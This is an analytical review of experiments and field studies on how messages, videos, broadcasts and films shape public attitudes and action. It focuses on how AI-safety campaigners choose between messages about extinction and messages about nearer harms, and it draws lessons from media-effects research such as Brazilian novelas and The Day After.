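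An economics student at Berkeley asked donors on Manifund for $14,800 to fund a study that would improve the weights. The student would hold eight watch parties of ten people each to measure how well viewers understood a video and whether they wanted to learn more. Trained raters would also score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos. The results would help replace Abramovitch's guesses about fidelity. But 80 people in Berkeley who are willing to watch AI safety videos for 90 minutes in return for a stipend are a poor guide to how millions of YouTube viewers respond.

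Commercial advertisers, who have far more money at stake, haven't solved the problem either. *As Is Measurement Landscape in the Creator Economy* (2026), from the online advertising trade body IAB, says that spending on creators is growing faster than companies' ability to measure what it achieves. Companies rely on each platform's own statistics, sales and brand studies, which aren't compatible with each other. Some of their tools would still suit campaigners. YouTube offers advertisers "brand lift" studies, which survey people who saw an advertisement and similar people who didn't. A nonprofit that pays to promote its videos could use the same method to ask whether viewers think AI companies should let outsiders test their models.

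## Experiments on messages about AI

Researchers can run a stricter version of a brand lift study before anyone films the advertisement. They recruit a few thousand people, randomly assign them to groups that read different texts, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the texts.

Most of the recent experiments bear on a dispute among people who warn about AI. Some want to lead with human extinction because they fear it most. Others want to lead with harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, because they think the public will do more about them.

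### Which harms make people want to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted to learn which harms prompt people who worry about AI to act. Its funding proposal on Manifund describes a "mobilization gap", in which most people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI but few join a campaign. In early 2026 the group tested 11 arguments about AI's harms in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The harms included environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction.

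Environmental damage made people most willing to act, according to the group's own summary on ZNetwork. It scored 100 on the group's index of willingness to act. Job losses scored 58, although they are the harm people mention most often without prompting. Damage to relationships scored 38, and extinction came last at 14.

These scores aren't percentages of people. The environment presumably has the maximum because it ranked first, and this kind of index can make a small gap look large. If 30 percent of those who read about the environment were willing to write to a politician, compared with 25 percent of those who read about extinction, rescaling could turn those figures into 100 and 14. A campaigner choosing between the two messages would want to know that the gap was five points.

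Participants in the trial could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. Signing is better evidence of commitment than a stated intention, but the total combines readers of all the arguments, so it doesn't confirm the ranking. If each person read one argument, about 315 people read each. With a quarter of them signing, the signing rates for two arguments would have to differ by about ten percentage points for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more trustworthy than the order in the middle.

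Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This fits the group's 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, which named anger as the most obvious ingredient of a movement. However, the researchers could randomly assign arguments but not emotions. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may get angrier reading any of the texts and also be more likely to sign any petition. To test whether anger causes action, researchers would need to randomly assign people a calm or an infuriating version of the same facts.

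Social Change Lab also has ties to people who would welcome its main result. Its proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders, and the ZNetwork article reports that this fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The article also urges climate campaigners to fight data centres. Social Change Lab registered its plans in advance, which limits bias in the analysis, but bias could still have affected how the 11 texts were written. A gripping text about drinking water would outperform a dull one about superintelligence even if the two subjects were equally moving.

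An online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur provides some independent evidence for the environmental result. A negative message about AI's environmental effects raised support for regulation, and who delivered it made little difference.

### What a ranking can show

In the other well-known comparison, jobs ranked first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that the Seismic Foundation and its partners ran on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

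Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came close behind and were the most consistent, since all three did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

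MaxDiff is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if asked about them one at a time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in this test, so chance can't explain much of the order. But the test had no control group, and nobody measured what respondents believed or did before and after. Respondents also had to pick a worst message whenever they picked a best, so positive scores for some messages have to be balanced by negative scores for others, even if all 18 are persuasive.

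For example, suppose a message about children would get an extra 6 people in 100 to write to a politician, a message about jobs an extra 4, and a message about extinction an extra 2. Suppose instead that the children message would get one more person in 100 to write, the jobs message one fewer, and the extinction message three fewer. Respondents who judged the messages perfectly would rank them the same way in both cases, but a campaigner would want to use all three messages in the first case and only the children message in the second.

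Respondents also had to predict what would move them, which people often do badly. And a theme's rank depends on the three messages used to represent it. One mental health message, in which a user describes AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average score. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that respondents chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes the test as showing which topics "truly drive action", but a ranking can't establish that.

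| | Social Change Lab | Seismic Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,467 British adults | 1,063 Americans |
| Task | Read about a harm, then report willingness to act | Pick the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times |
| First place | Environmental damage | Jobs, with children close behind |
| Last place | Extinction | Existential risk |
| A theme it left out | Children and AI companions | Environmental damage |

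Since each study left out a theme that did well in the other, nobody knows whether messages about the environment would do better than messages about children. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), from the US research firm Engagious, also reports widespread concern about AI's effects on children's education and development, which suggests that Seismic's result for children wasn't just due to its wording.

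The disagreement about jobs is harder to explain by what was on the list, because both studies included jobs. Seismic's own focus groups offer a likely reason. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A bookkeeper may well choose "AI will replace bookkeepers" as the most compelling of four messages, then sign up for an evening course instead of a petition. Retraining wouldn't help a family worried about a data centre planned next to its reservoir, but the family could object at a council meeting.

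Another possible reason is that a message about jobs tells people little they don't already believe. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI hasn't become a more polarising issue. They found limited knowledge of the technology, widespread pessimism about its effects on work, and substantial demand for government action. Where pessimism is that common, another page about unemployment may change very little, even if people would pick unemployment from a list.

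### Whether one fear displaces another

These rankings encourage campaigners to think of messages as rivals. Ibison made the stronger claim that stories of doom hide AI's present harms, and many people who work on bias or surveillance agree with her. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

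People who read the headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

This answers only part of the objection. Newspapers have limited front-page space, and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. If editors and legislators gave that space and time to extinction, discrimination would get less, even if every reader still cared about both. Hoes and Gilardi studied what individuals worry about, so testing this part of the objection would require studying newspapers and parliaments.

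Social Change Lab found a further sign that concerns can reinforce each other. People who read about AI in warfare became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction itself. A plausible explanation is that readers can picture an army handing decisions to a machine, but the word "extinction" gives them no sense of how it would happen. rcc complained that MIRI's advertisement had the same problem.

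*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, an older experiment, supports the idea that the story matters. The researchers tested stories on 1,794 people, using GPT-4 to write the first drafts in June 2023. Stories with an identifiable victim raised concern about AI more than stories without one, apparently because they were more vivid. Chatbots were still new then, so the size of the effect may have changed. The researchers also noted that vividness can go too far, as it may have in the television series *Chernobyl* with nuclear power.

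### Vocabulary, definitions and messengers

Many critics of the AI industry object to describing chatbots with words like "thinking" or "deciding." They argue that such words make chatbots seem more capable than they are, which helps companies exaggerate what their products can do. Some also blame this language for the fear that machines will turn against people.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests videos on YouTube, and edited each into two versions with the same content, one that described AI in human terms and one that didn't. In the first version, for example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they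 do", while in the second nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". American participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of one version, and then answered similar questions. The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

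Hou and colleagues found that the choice of words made little or no difference. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit there being no effect with how well they fit there being one. A Bayes factor can give evidence that an effect is absent or small, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

They also gave a fifth group unedited articles about AI's catastrophic dangers, called the "Doomsday" packet. It changed readers' views substantially, which shows that the questions used for the main result could detect a change when a text caused one. Readers of the packet also began to describe AI in more human terms, apparently because of its warnings, even though describing AI in human terms did little to make readers worry about it.

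One flaw in the experiment is that Hou and colleagues excluded participants who did badly on a reading test taken after the assigned text. This removed 19 percent of those who read the plain version about language models, 12.5 percent of those who read the humanlike version, and 3 percent of the Doomsday group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed slightly, which could matter for small effects but probably didn't hide a large effect of vocabulary. The researchers leave open whether hearing for years that chatbots think could have an effect that reading eight pages didn't.

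Explaining what AI is can change how people think about it. FrameWorks Institute, a US organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested several definitions of AI in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). About 21 percent of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as conscious. FrameWorks then tried its most promising frames in six group discussions with 36 people, because people often reason differently in company. An advocate who wants the public to stop thinking of AI as a mind would probably do better to explain in a press release that AI detects patterns in data than to remove every verb like "decides".

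Campaigners often cite expert agreement to make their messages more credible. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which many leading researchers signed. In Seismic's test, messages about jobs and children did better when they described a risk than when they appealed to consensus or to what other people think. This result and Brodeur's finding that the messenger mattered little suggest that expert agreement doesn't add much to a message people already find plausible. It could still matter for extinction, because the danger is hard to imagine and most people have no experience to judge it by. A fair test would give all participants the same explanation of the danger but tell only half of them how many experts share the concern.

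The industry's supporters face similar problems. In August 2026, Engagious tested a script in favour of AI safety against a "techno-optimistic" one. Respondents didn't believe many of the optimistic script's claims about miraculous health benefits. When the firm replaced one of the arguments for safety with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", the new argument scored much better, slightly more so with liberals than with conservatives. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

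However, Engagious calls the optimistic script the "opposition" script, and a side that chooses its opponents' arguments rarely loses to them. The industry's own advisers would presumably have talked about cheaper medicine or a shorter working week instead of miracles. Some of them are running their own tests. In *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK*, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) used randomised groups in a survey of 2,004 British adults to find out which arguments about AI shift attitudes. They work for Teneo, a communications consultancy, and also polled 102 members of Parliament, which few campaigners for AI safety could afford to do regularly.

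### From attitudes to action

Almost all these experiments rely on what people say right after reading a message. But campaigners want people to act, and there are good reasons to doubt that the message people like best is the one that gets them to do so.

One reason comes from a climate movement experiment described in LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters worked with Extinction Rebellion UK to show advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements politely invited people to take part, and others urgently told them to. The researchers also varied the pictures.

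The messages that people said they preferred did worse on Facebook. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) gives its practical advice in its title. If Extinction Rebellion had chosen its advertisements by survey, as Seismic did with its messages, it would have chosen the ones that did worse. But engaging with an advertisement is very different from attending an event. Advertising systems like Facebook's also tend to show each version to the users predicted to respond to it, so two versions can get different results partly because different people saw them.

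The most thorough evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, for causes including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A control group talked to a chatbot about something neutral. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Participants counted as signing only if they then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to accept emails from the organisation behind the petition.

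The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave about £0.08 more of a bonus payment to the organisation and were 11.3 points more likely to keep their donation there when offered the chance to switch it to another charity.

The researchers then compared effects on attitudes with effects on behaviour. The chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Both figures are uncertain because so few versions were tested. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to just over 0.5, and with eight versions the range is wider.

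The results for particular strategies are more convincing. In the second experiment, a chatbot that filled the conversation with facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. In both experiments, the versions of the chatbot that people said they learned more from tended to change attitudes more, but they didn't produce more signatures.

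Hackenburg and colleagues think persuading and mobilising are different tasks. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. This is relevant to the disagreement between Miotti, who thinks campaigners must first inform the public, and Wiblin, who thinks most people already agree. If Wiblin is right, another explanation of the dangers will add little, and campaigners should focus on giving people something easy to do, as the Siliconversations video did.

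The worst strategy raised signing by 16 points and the best by 24, so having the conversation at all mattered more than how the chatbot argued. Campaigners who argue about the ideal message may be focusing on the smaller factor. However, the strategies varied how the chatbot argued for a person's assigned petition, not the subject it raised, so the experiments don't show whether arguments about water or about extinction would get more signatures for a law on AI.

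The researchers paid everyone to take part, and they warn that it may be hard to get unpaid people to spend seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot. Signing a petition also takes less effort than attending a protest. Social Change Lab's petition has the same weakness, and the group says in its proposal that the project could fail because messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anyone outside it.

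### How long persuasion lasts

If a campaign wants people to email a politician before a vote, its message only has to change their minds for a few minutes. But if it relies on voters to punish a politician for inaction, they have to remember the reason until the election, and most experiments end long before then.

*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reviews two experiments in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less sceptical about climate change. About 36 percent of the effect remained after a month in one experiment, but the effect disappeared within two weeks in the other. On these figures, a campaigner who measures a ten-point change straight after a video should plan for zero to four points to remain a month later. The Existential Risk Observatory reported that the effects of its articles and videos lasted, but it was evaluating its own work.

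Supporters of narrative change hope repetition will solve this problem, because no single story has to persuade anyone if people keep encountering the same idea. In a more active version of this theory, MIRI (2024) expects people to hear about extinction risk through "wave" content, such as a talk show or social media post, and then look up "rock" content, such as a book, that will still be available years later.

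Experiments that show people a message once can't test either theory. To test repetition, researchers could give one group a single long argument and another the same points in short remarks spread over two months, then question both groups again some weeks later. The short remarks might have less effect because people barely notice them, or more because people keep being reminded of the points.

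Even that experiment would miss one effect that supporters of narrative change hope for. People who hear the same idea from a colleague, a newspaper and a film may also start to believe that everybody else accepts it. An experiment that treats each participant separately can't create that impression.

MIRI's theory depends less on repetition, because someone who looks up a book has chosen to pay attention. But it also depends on viewers looking something up after a talk show, and it is uncertain how many do.

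### The case for leading with extinction

Extinction came last in both rankings, and Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it isn't an effective theme for engaging the public. They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to engage with anything remote from their own experience. They also note that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

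The first of these reasons is the weakest. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to the views they already have. A group of laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments in a project called Many Labs 4 and failed. The third reason is more convincing and is consistent with the identifiable victim effect. But it supports telling better stories about catastrophe as much as it supports talking about something else.

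Campaigners who lead with extinction can also point out that a message can rank last and still persuade people. The Doomsday packet changed readers' minds in one sitting. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, after people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence, 52 percent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The true figures are probably lower, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear, but they would have to be far lower to support the view that most people can't engage with the subject.

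A more important argument is that people mobilised over an issue such as water can win everything they ask for without making AI any safer. The ZNetwork article gives an example from Uruguay, where campaigners found out in court that Google's planned data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google reduced the size of the project, dropped water cooling and went ahead. This was a victory for people who needed the water, but someone who wanted a limit on superintelligence would have gained nothing from it except perhaps some allies.

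Legislators can misunderstand a vague message too. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* discusses an AI safety bill whose supporters thought it might have passed if they had watered it down further. The essay draws the opposite lesson from the reactions of Senator Ted Cruz, who warned of falling behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that regulation would entrench existing companies. It argues that they saw the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a promising industry because nobody had made them understand that it was about extinction. But they may have understood this and not believed that the danger was real, in which case plainer language would not have helped. Asking legislators in private what they think a bill is for would help to distinguish these explanations.

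Averages also hide the people who matter most to some campaigns. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video about data centres and 100 of them sign a petition, while another 1,000 watch a video about extinction and 20 sign, but one of those 20 later works on AI safety for a decade. A group like 80,000 Hours might prefer the second video, but Social Change Lab and Seismic would both rank the first higher. Neither of their studies measured outcomes this rare, or had enough participants to detect them.

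If an organisation founded to prevent extinction campaigned on water bills without disclosing that aim, its opponents would quickly find its founders' old articles about extinction. The industry's super PACs already accuse the AI safety movement of having hidden motives, and such a campaign would strengthen their case. This problem doesn't apply to a group that cares about water, or to one that argues openly that the same companies are causing several problems.

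Many people in the field hope to combine the two approaches. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Cathy Rogers, who works with Social Change Lab, told Transformer that both movements deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate", and that AI safety could learn from the climate movement's variety of strategies and tactics. The MacArthur guide's advice to start from a doorway reflects the same hope.

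Nobody has tested well whether concern about a nearer issue, such as data centres, makes people more willing to act on the risks of superintelligence. The effect of the warfare text on fears of extinction is encouraging, but warfare is closer to extinction than water use is. In a better test, researchers would explain the risks of superintelligence to people who had signed a petition about a data centre a few months earlier, then compare their willingness to act with that of similar people who had never signed any petition. If the signers were no more willing, support for one campaign would not carry over to the other, and a group like ControlAI could learn very little from the public's greater interest in data centres about how to get a limit on superintelligence.

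Until someone does this, the choice of message depends mostly on what a group is asking for. The evidence favours messages about nearer harms if the group wants as many signatures as possible on a general petition for AI regulation. A group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence has to mention it eventually, and would probably do better to explain step by step how superintelligence could kill people than to repeat that it might.

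## Field and natural experiments on broadcasts and films

Economists and psychologists have measured the effects of soap operas, reality shows and films, either by randomly assigning people to a programme or by using accidental differences in how television spread. Survey experiments that show each person a single message don't reproduce the way people watch a television serial, which they follow for months, often with their families, knowing that many of their neighbours are watching too. Very little of the research on broadcasts and films concerns AI, but it includes the strongest evidence that media can change what large numbers of people do.

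### Where television arrived first

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although no government had adopted a population policy and advertising contraception had been illegal for a time. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) examines whether television contributed to the decline. Most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, of a single network, Rede Globo, which showed very small families. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 novelas, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one.

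Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, which created a natural experiment. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births in places that already had the signal with births in places that did not yet have it, after allowing for permanent differences between the places. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes their main finding that where Globo was available, a woman was 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, which is 5 percent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. On these estimates, the signal accounts for about 7 percent of the fall in Brazilian fertility.

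Brazilian governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo went first to places where families were about to shrink anyway. In a 2008 draft, La Ferrara and colleagues also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They found that births did not start to fall in an area before Globo arrived, and that Globo's presence in neighbouring areas did not predict births locally.

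The expansion of a second network, SBT, which showed programmes imported from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on births. This suggests that Globo did not reduce births merely by getting people to watch television, for instance by keeping them up late. SBT probably reached many places that already had Globo, however, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. Globo's effect was larger for women close in age to the heroines of that year's novelas. Parents also copied the characters' names. In areas with Globo's signal, there was a 33 percent chance that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 percent in areas without it.

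The novelas had no significant effect on women under 25 and the most effect on women aged 35 to 44, who tended to stop having children sooner. Many of these older women presumably already had reasons to want no more children, so the novelas may have made an existing wish seem normal. Nobody had set out to lower the birth rate, though some of the writers hoped to change Brazil. Several had been in trouble with the military government and saw novelas as a way to spread ideas such as women's independence.

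*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used a similar design in rural India. The data came from surveys of households in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and cable television reached 21 of these villages during 2002 and 2003. Within the year that cable arrived, women became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, less likely to want their next child to be a son, and less likely to be pregnant. They also reported more control over their own lives.

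The Indian evidence is weaker than the Brazilian. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran Jensen and Oster's analysis and reproduced most of the results, but found no effect on women without any education, who made up 54 percent of the sample. They also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions about beating. Jensen and Oster reported it as asking whether a husband could beat his wife if her family failed to give expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money or spent it on herself. Without this question, which had contributed the most to the result, the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, cable had no effect.

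The sample was also small for this purpose, with 15 households per village and only about 315 that got cable during the survey. Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn that some of the significant results may be false positives. Jensen and Oster's study didn't use data on what people watched, so it can't show whether soap operas, news or advertisements were responsible. In Brazil, the effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women, but in India it was absent among the least educated.

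Some of the Indian women may have kept their old opinions but learned from television which answers an interviewer would approve of. Their answers would then be a poor measure of their private beliefs, though public culture would still have changed, because the women would have learned something about what other people accept.

### What listeners think other people accept

In 2004 and 2005, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested whether a radio soap opera could change perceived norms (what people think others believe or do) in Rwanda, where a radio station had encouraged the genocide of 1994. Her paper *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* describes the programme, *New Dawn*, which told the story of two fictional communities that come into conflict over land. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace, defying leaders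 who want violence. Other characters explain where prejudice comes from and how people recover from trauma.

Paluck chose 12 communities, matched them in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants visited each community with a stereo and played four 20-minute episodes to the same 40 adults, who chatted and shared drinks as they listened. The station was also broadcasting *New Dawn* nationally, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it and promised them a stereo and the whole series on cassette at the end.

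After a year, the programme had done little to persuade listeners of its lessons. *New Dawn* listeners were no more likely than the others to think that bystanders share responsibility for violence, and they were less likely to think that traumatised people can recover. In group discussions, they blamed violence on "evil people" more often (17.4 percent of comments, compared with 4.9 percent among the others), although the programme taught that ordinary people become violent.

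Listeners' answers about norms did change. Someone with a 50 percent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40 percent chance after a year of *New Dawn*. They were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences.

Paluck then watched how people behaved when they thought the study was over. At a farewell party, an assistant gave each community its stereo and cassettes and suggested that people decide how to share them. Someone usually proposed handing everything to the local authority. People in the six *New Dawn* groups raised a total of seven dissenting opinions, often suggesting that the group manage the stereo itself, compared with one in the six health groups.

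Paluck concludes that people who want to reduce prejudiced behaviour may do better to target norms than private beliefs. The evidence that behaviour changed is good for its size, since participants had no obvious reason to perform for the researchers, but it comes from 12 conversations. The contrast between norms and beliefs is less clear than it seems. For example, Paluck treated whether people should keep quiet about their disagreements as a question about norms, though a person could answer it with a private opinion. Answers to the question most plainly about other people, whether there was mistrust in the community, didn't change. Paluck recommends repeating the study with several questions for each idea.

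Her explanation of the mechanism is still plausible. People who hear a programme in a group learn what the characters think, as they would alone, but they also see their neighbours cheer for the couple and know that the neighbours have seen everyone else cheer. But all 12 communities listened in groups, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depended on listening together.

A trial in Nigeria tested this more directly with *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people, sex and HIV. According to J-PAL's *MTV Shuga*, the trial involved 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations. The researchers also varied the social messages viewers received and the people they watched with. *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, by Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera, reports that eight months later, people who had seen the drama were twice as likely to get tested for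 HIV as people who hadn't. Sexually transmitted infections also became less common among the women. The testing rate could still be low after doubling, but many trials never measure infections, and few follow people for eight months.

The variations in social messages and company made no significant difference. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the drama mostly worked on people as individuals, especially those absorbed in the story. A small difference between versions is hard to detect, so this result doesn't refute Paluck. The behaviours also differed. Someone can take an HIV test without telling anyone, but it is hard to marry outside one's group or contradict a village leader in secret. Both results make sense if perceived norms matter mainly for behaviour that other people can see.

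People have more reason to care what others think when their behaviour around AI is visible. A parent who wants to keep a child off AI companions may give in because every other family seems to allow them. A drama or local campaign could help such parents by showing them what others really think, even if it taught them nothing about the technology. Voting for a candidate who would regulate AI is private, so voters have less reason to care what their neighbours think.

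### A show that reached everywhere at once

The most famous American claim of this kind concerns *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality show about teenage mothers that began in June 2009. Critics had feared that it would glamorise teenage pregnancy. In January 2014, Wellesley College (2014) announced that one of its economists, Phillip Levine, and Melissa Kearney of the University of Maryland had found that the show reduced teenage births. Their draft attributed a 5.7 percent reduction to the show and its spin-off, about a third of the decline in the year and a half after the show began. *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, the published version (Kearney and Levine 2015), lowered the estimate to 4.3 percent, or about a quarter of the decline.

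MTV showed the programme nationwide from the start, so there was no place without it for comparison. Kearney and Levine instead compared 205 American television markets by how popular MTV already was in each. Young people in markets where it was more popular would presumably watch more of the new programme. If teenage births then fell faster in those markets than in the others, the programme might be the reason. This works only if births would have followed parallel paths across the markets without the programme.

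Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, tested that assumption by rerunning the analysis with 19 false starting dates, using only data from before the show began. Ten of the 19 produced a statistically significant effect, and nearly all the estimates were about as large as the estimate for the real date. The show couldn't have caused these effects because it hadn't aired yet, so something else about the places where MTV was popular must have been reducing births.

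In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine defend their result by arguing that births followed a curved path in the early 2000s, and that most placebo tests pass if each market is allowed its own curve. In that version, the real starting date still shows a significant reduction, and only three of 18 false dates show a significant effect, compared with about two expected by chance. They also argue that their critics' extra controls absorb the differences the method needs, and that births among white teenagers, who account for much of the effect, were following parallel paths.

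Kearney and Levine's own placebo test, which treats the show as if it had begun in early 2008, is less reassuring. It gives an estimate of −1.3, compared with −3.6 for the real date. They stress that −1.3 is not significantly different from zero, but its standard error is 1.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to 2.0. The test therefore cannot rule out a placebo effect as large as the one they attribute to the show.

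They also collected tweets from viewers who said the show made them want to take birth control. *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, by Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, found that the link between the show and such tweets and searches disappeared or reversed once the analysis included periods without new episodes. The tweets show that some viewers noticed the intended message, but someone who tweets about birth control may have been using it already.

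*16 and Pregnant* may have prevented some births, but this evidence doesn't establish that it did. The estimated effect depends on whether the analyst assumes straight or curved trends, so it is much weaker evidence than an effect that appears whenever a broadcast signal arrives. The results of other programmes are another reason to doubt such a large effect. In 2010, the US government awarded $100 million to 102 projects to prevent teenage pregnancy, and more than 90 percent of them used randomised evaluations. According to Jaeger and colleagues, few of the projects changed teenagers' sexual behaviour or use of contraception.

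An evaluator of a YouTube video about AI has the same problem as Kearney and Levine, because the video appears everywhere at once. If a state where science channels are popular sends more emails to Congress about AI after such a video, the video may not have caused the increase. The state's residents may also work in technology, read more news about AI and have been getting more worried for years. A creator could measure the video's effect by promoting it in a random half of the country's television markets first and in the rest two months later, which would deliberately create the kind of comparison that Globo created by accident.

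### Films made to warn

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. Mental Floss reports that 100 million people watched it, on 62 percent of the televisions in use that night. Anyone who hopes a film will get the public to take AI seriously is likely to see it as a model.

The boldest claim about the film is that it changed American nuclear policy. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) lists Ronald Reagan's viewing of it among the events that led him to reverse his rhetoric and policy. But the article also describes Reagan as a nuclear abolitionist already, though his staff had hidden this for political reasons. It also describes how a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles that September, and how the Soviet Union mistook a NATO exercise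 for possible preparations for war in November. Reagan was already inclined to change course and had two near disasters to push him, so it is hard to say what the film added.

If the film changed Reagan's mind, it did so at a screening for the president, and broadcasting it to 100 million other people wasn't necessary for that. This account supports arranging private screenings for heads of government. The case for a mass broadcast would need evidence that the public changed its views and that politicians responded.

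Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, studied the first of these steps. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. They wanted to know how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They write that their findings contradict the impression given by news reports of opinion polls. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the film made the issue more salient and mobilised people. Even if that reading is right, the study does not show whether viewers' concern led to changes in missiles or treaties. Because the first survey took place two weeks before the broadcast, other causes could also explain changes in people's answers, including the enormous publicity before the broadcast, which reached people who never watched.

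Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would make viewers less willing to work against nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing them a clear way to prevent it. He tested this on 63 students, too few to settle the matter, but the concern applies at least as much to films about AI. By 1983, a large movement was campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons, so a frightened viewer could find a group to join and a simple demand to support. Someone who finishes a film about superintelligence may instead find one organisation that wants to ban it, another that wants outside testing and a third that recommends changing careers.

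*The Day After* is also a difficult case for the view that campaigners shouldn't lead with extinction, since the threat it showed could have ended civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues, who hold this view, reply that nuclear war was never abstract in the way an AI takeover is, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

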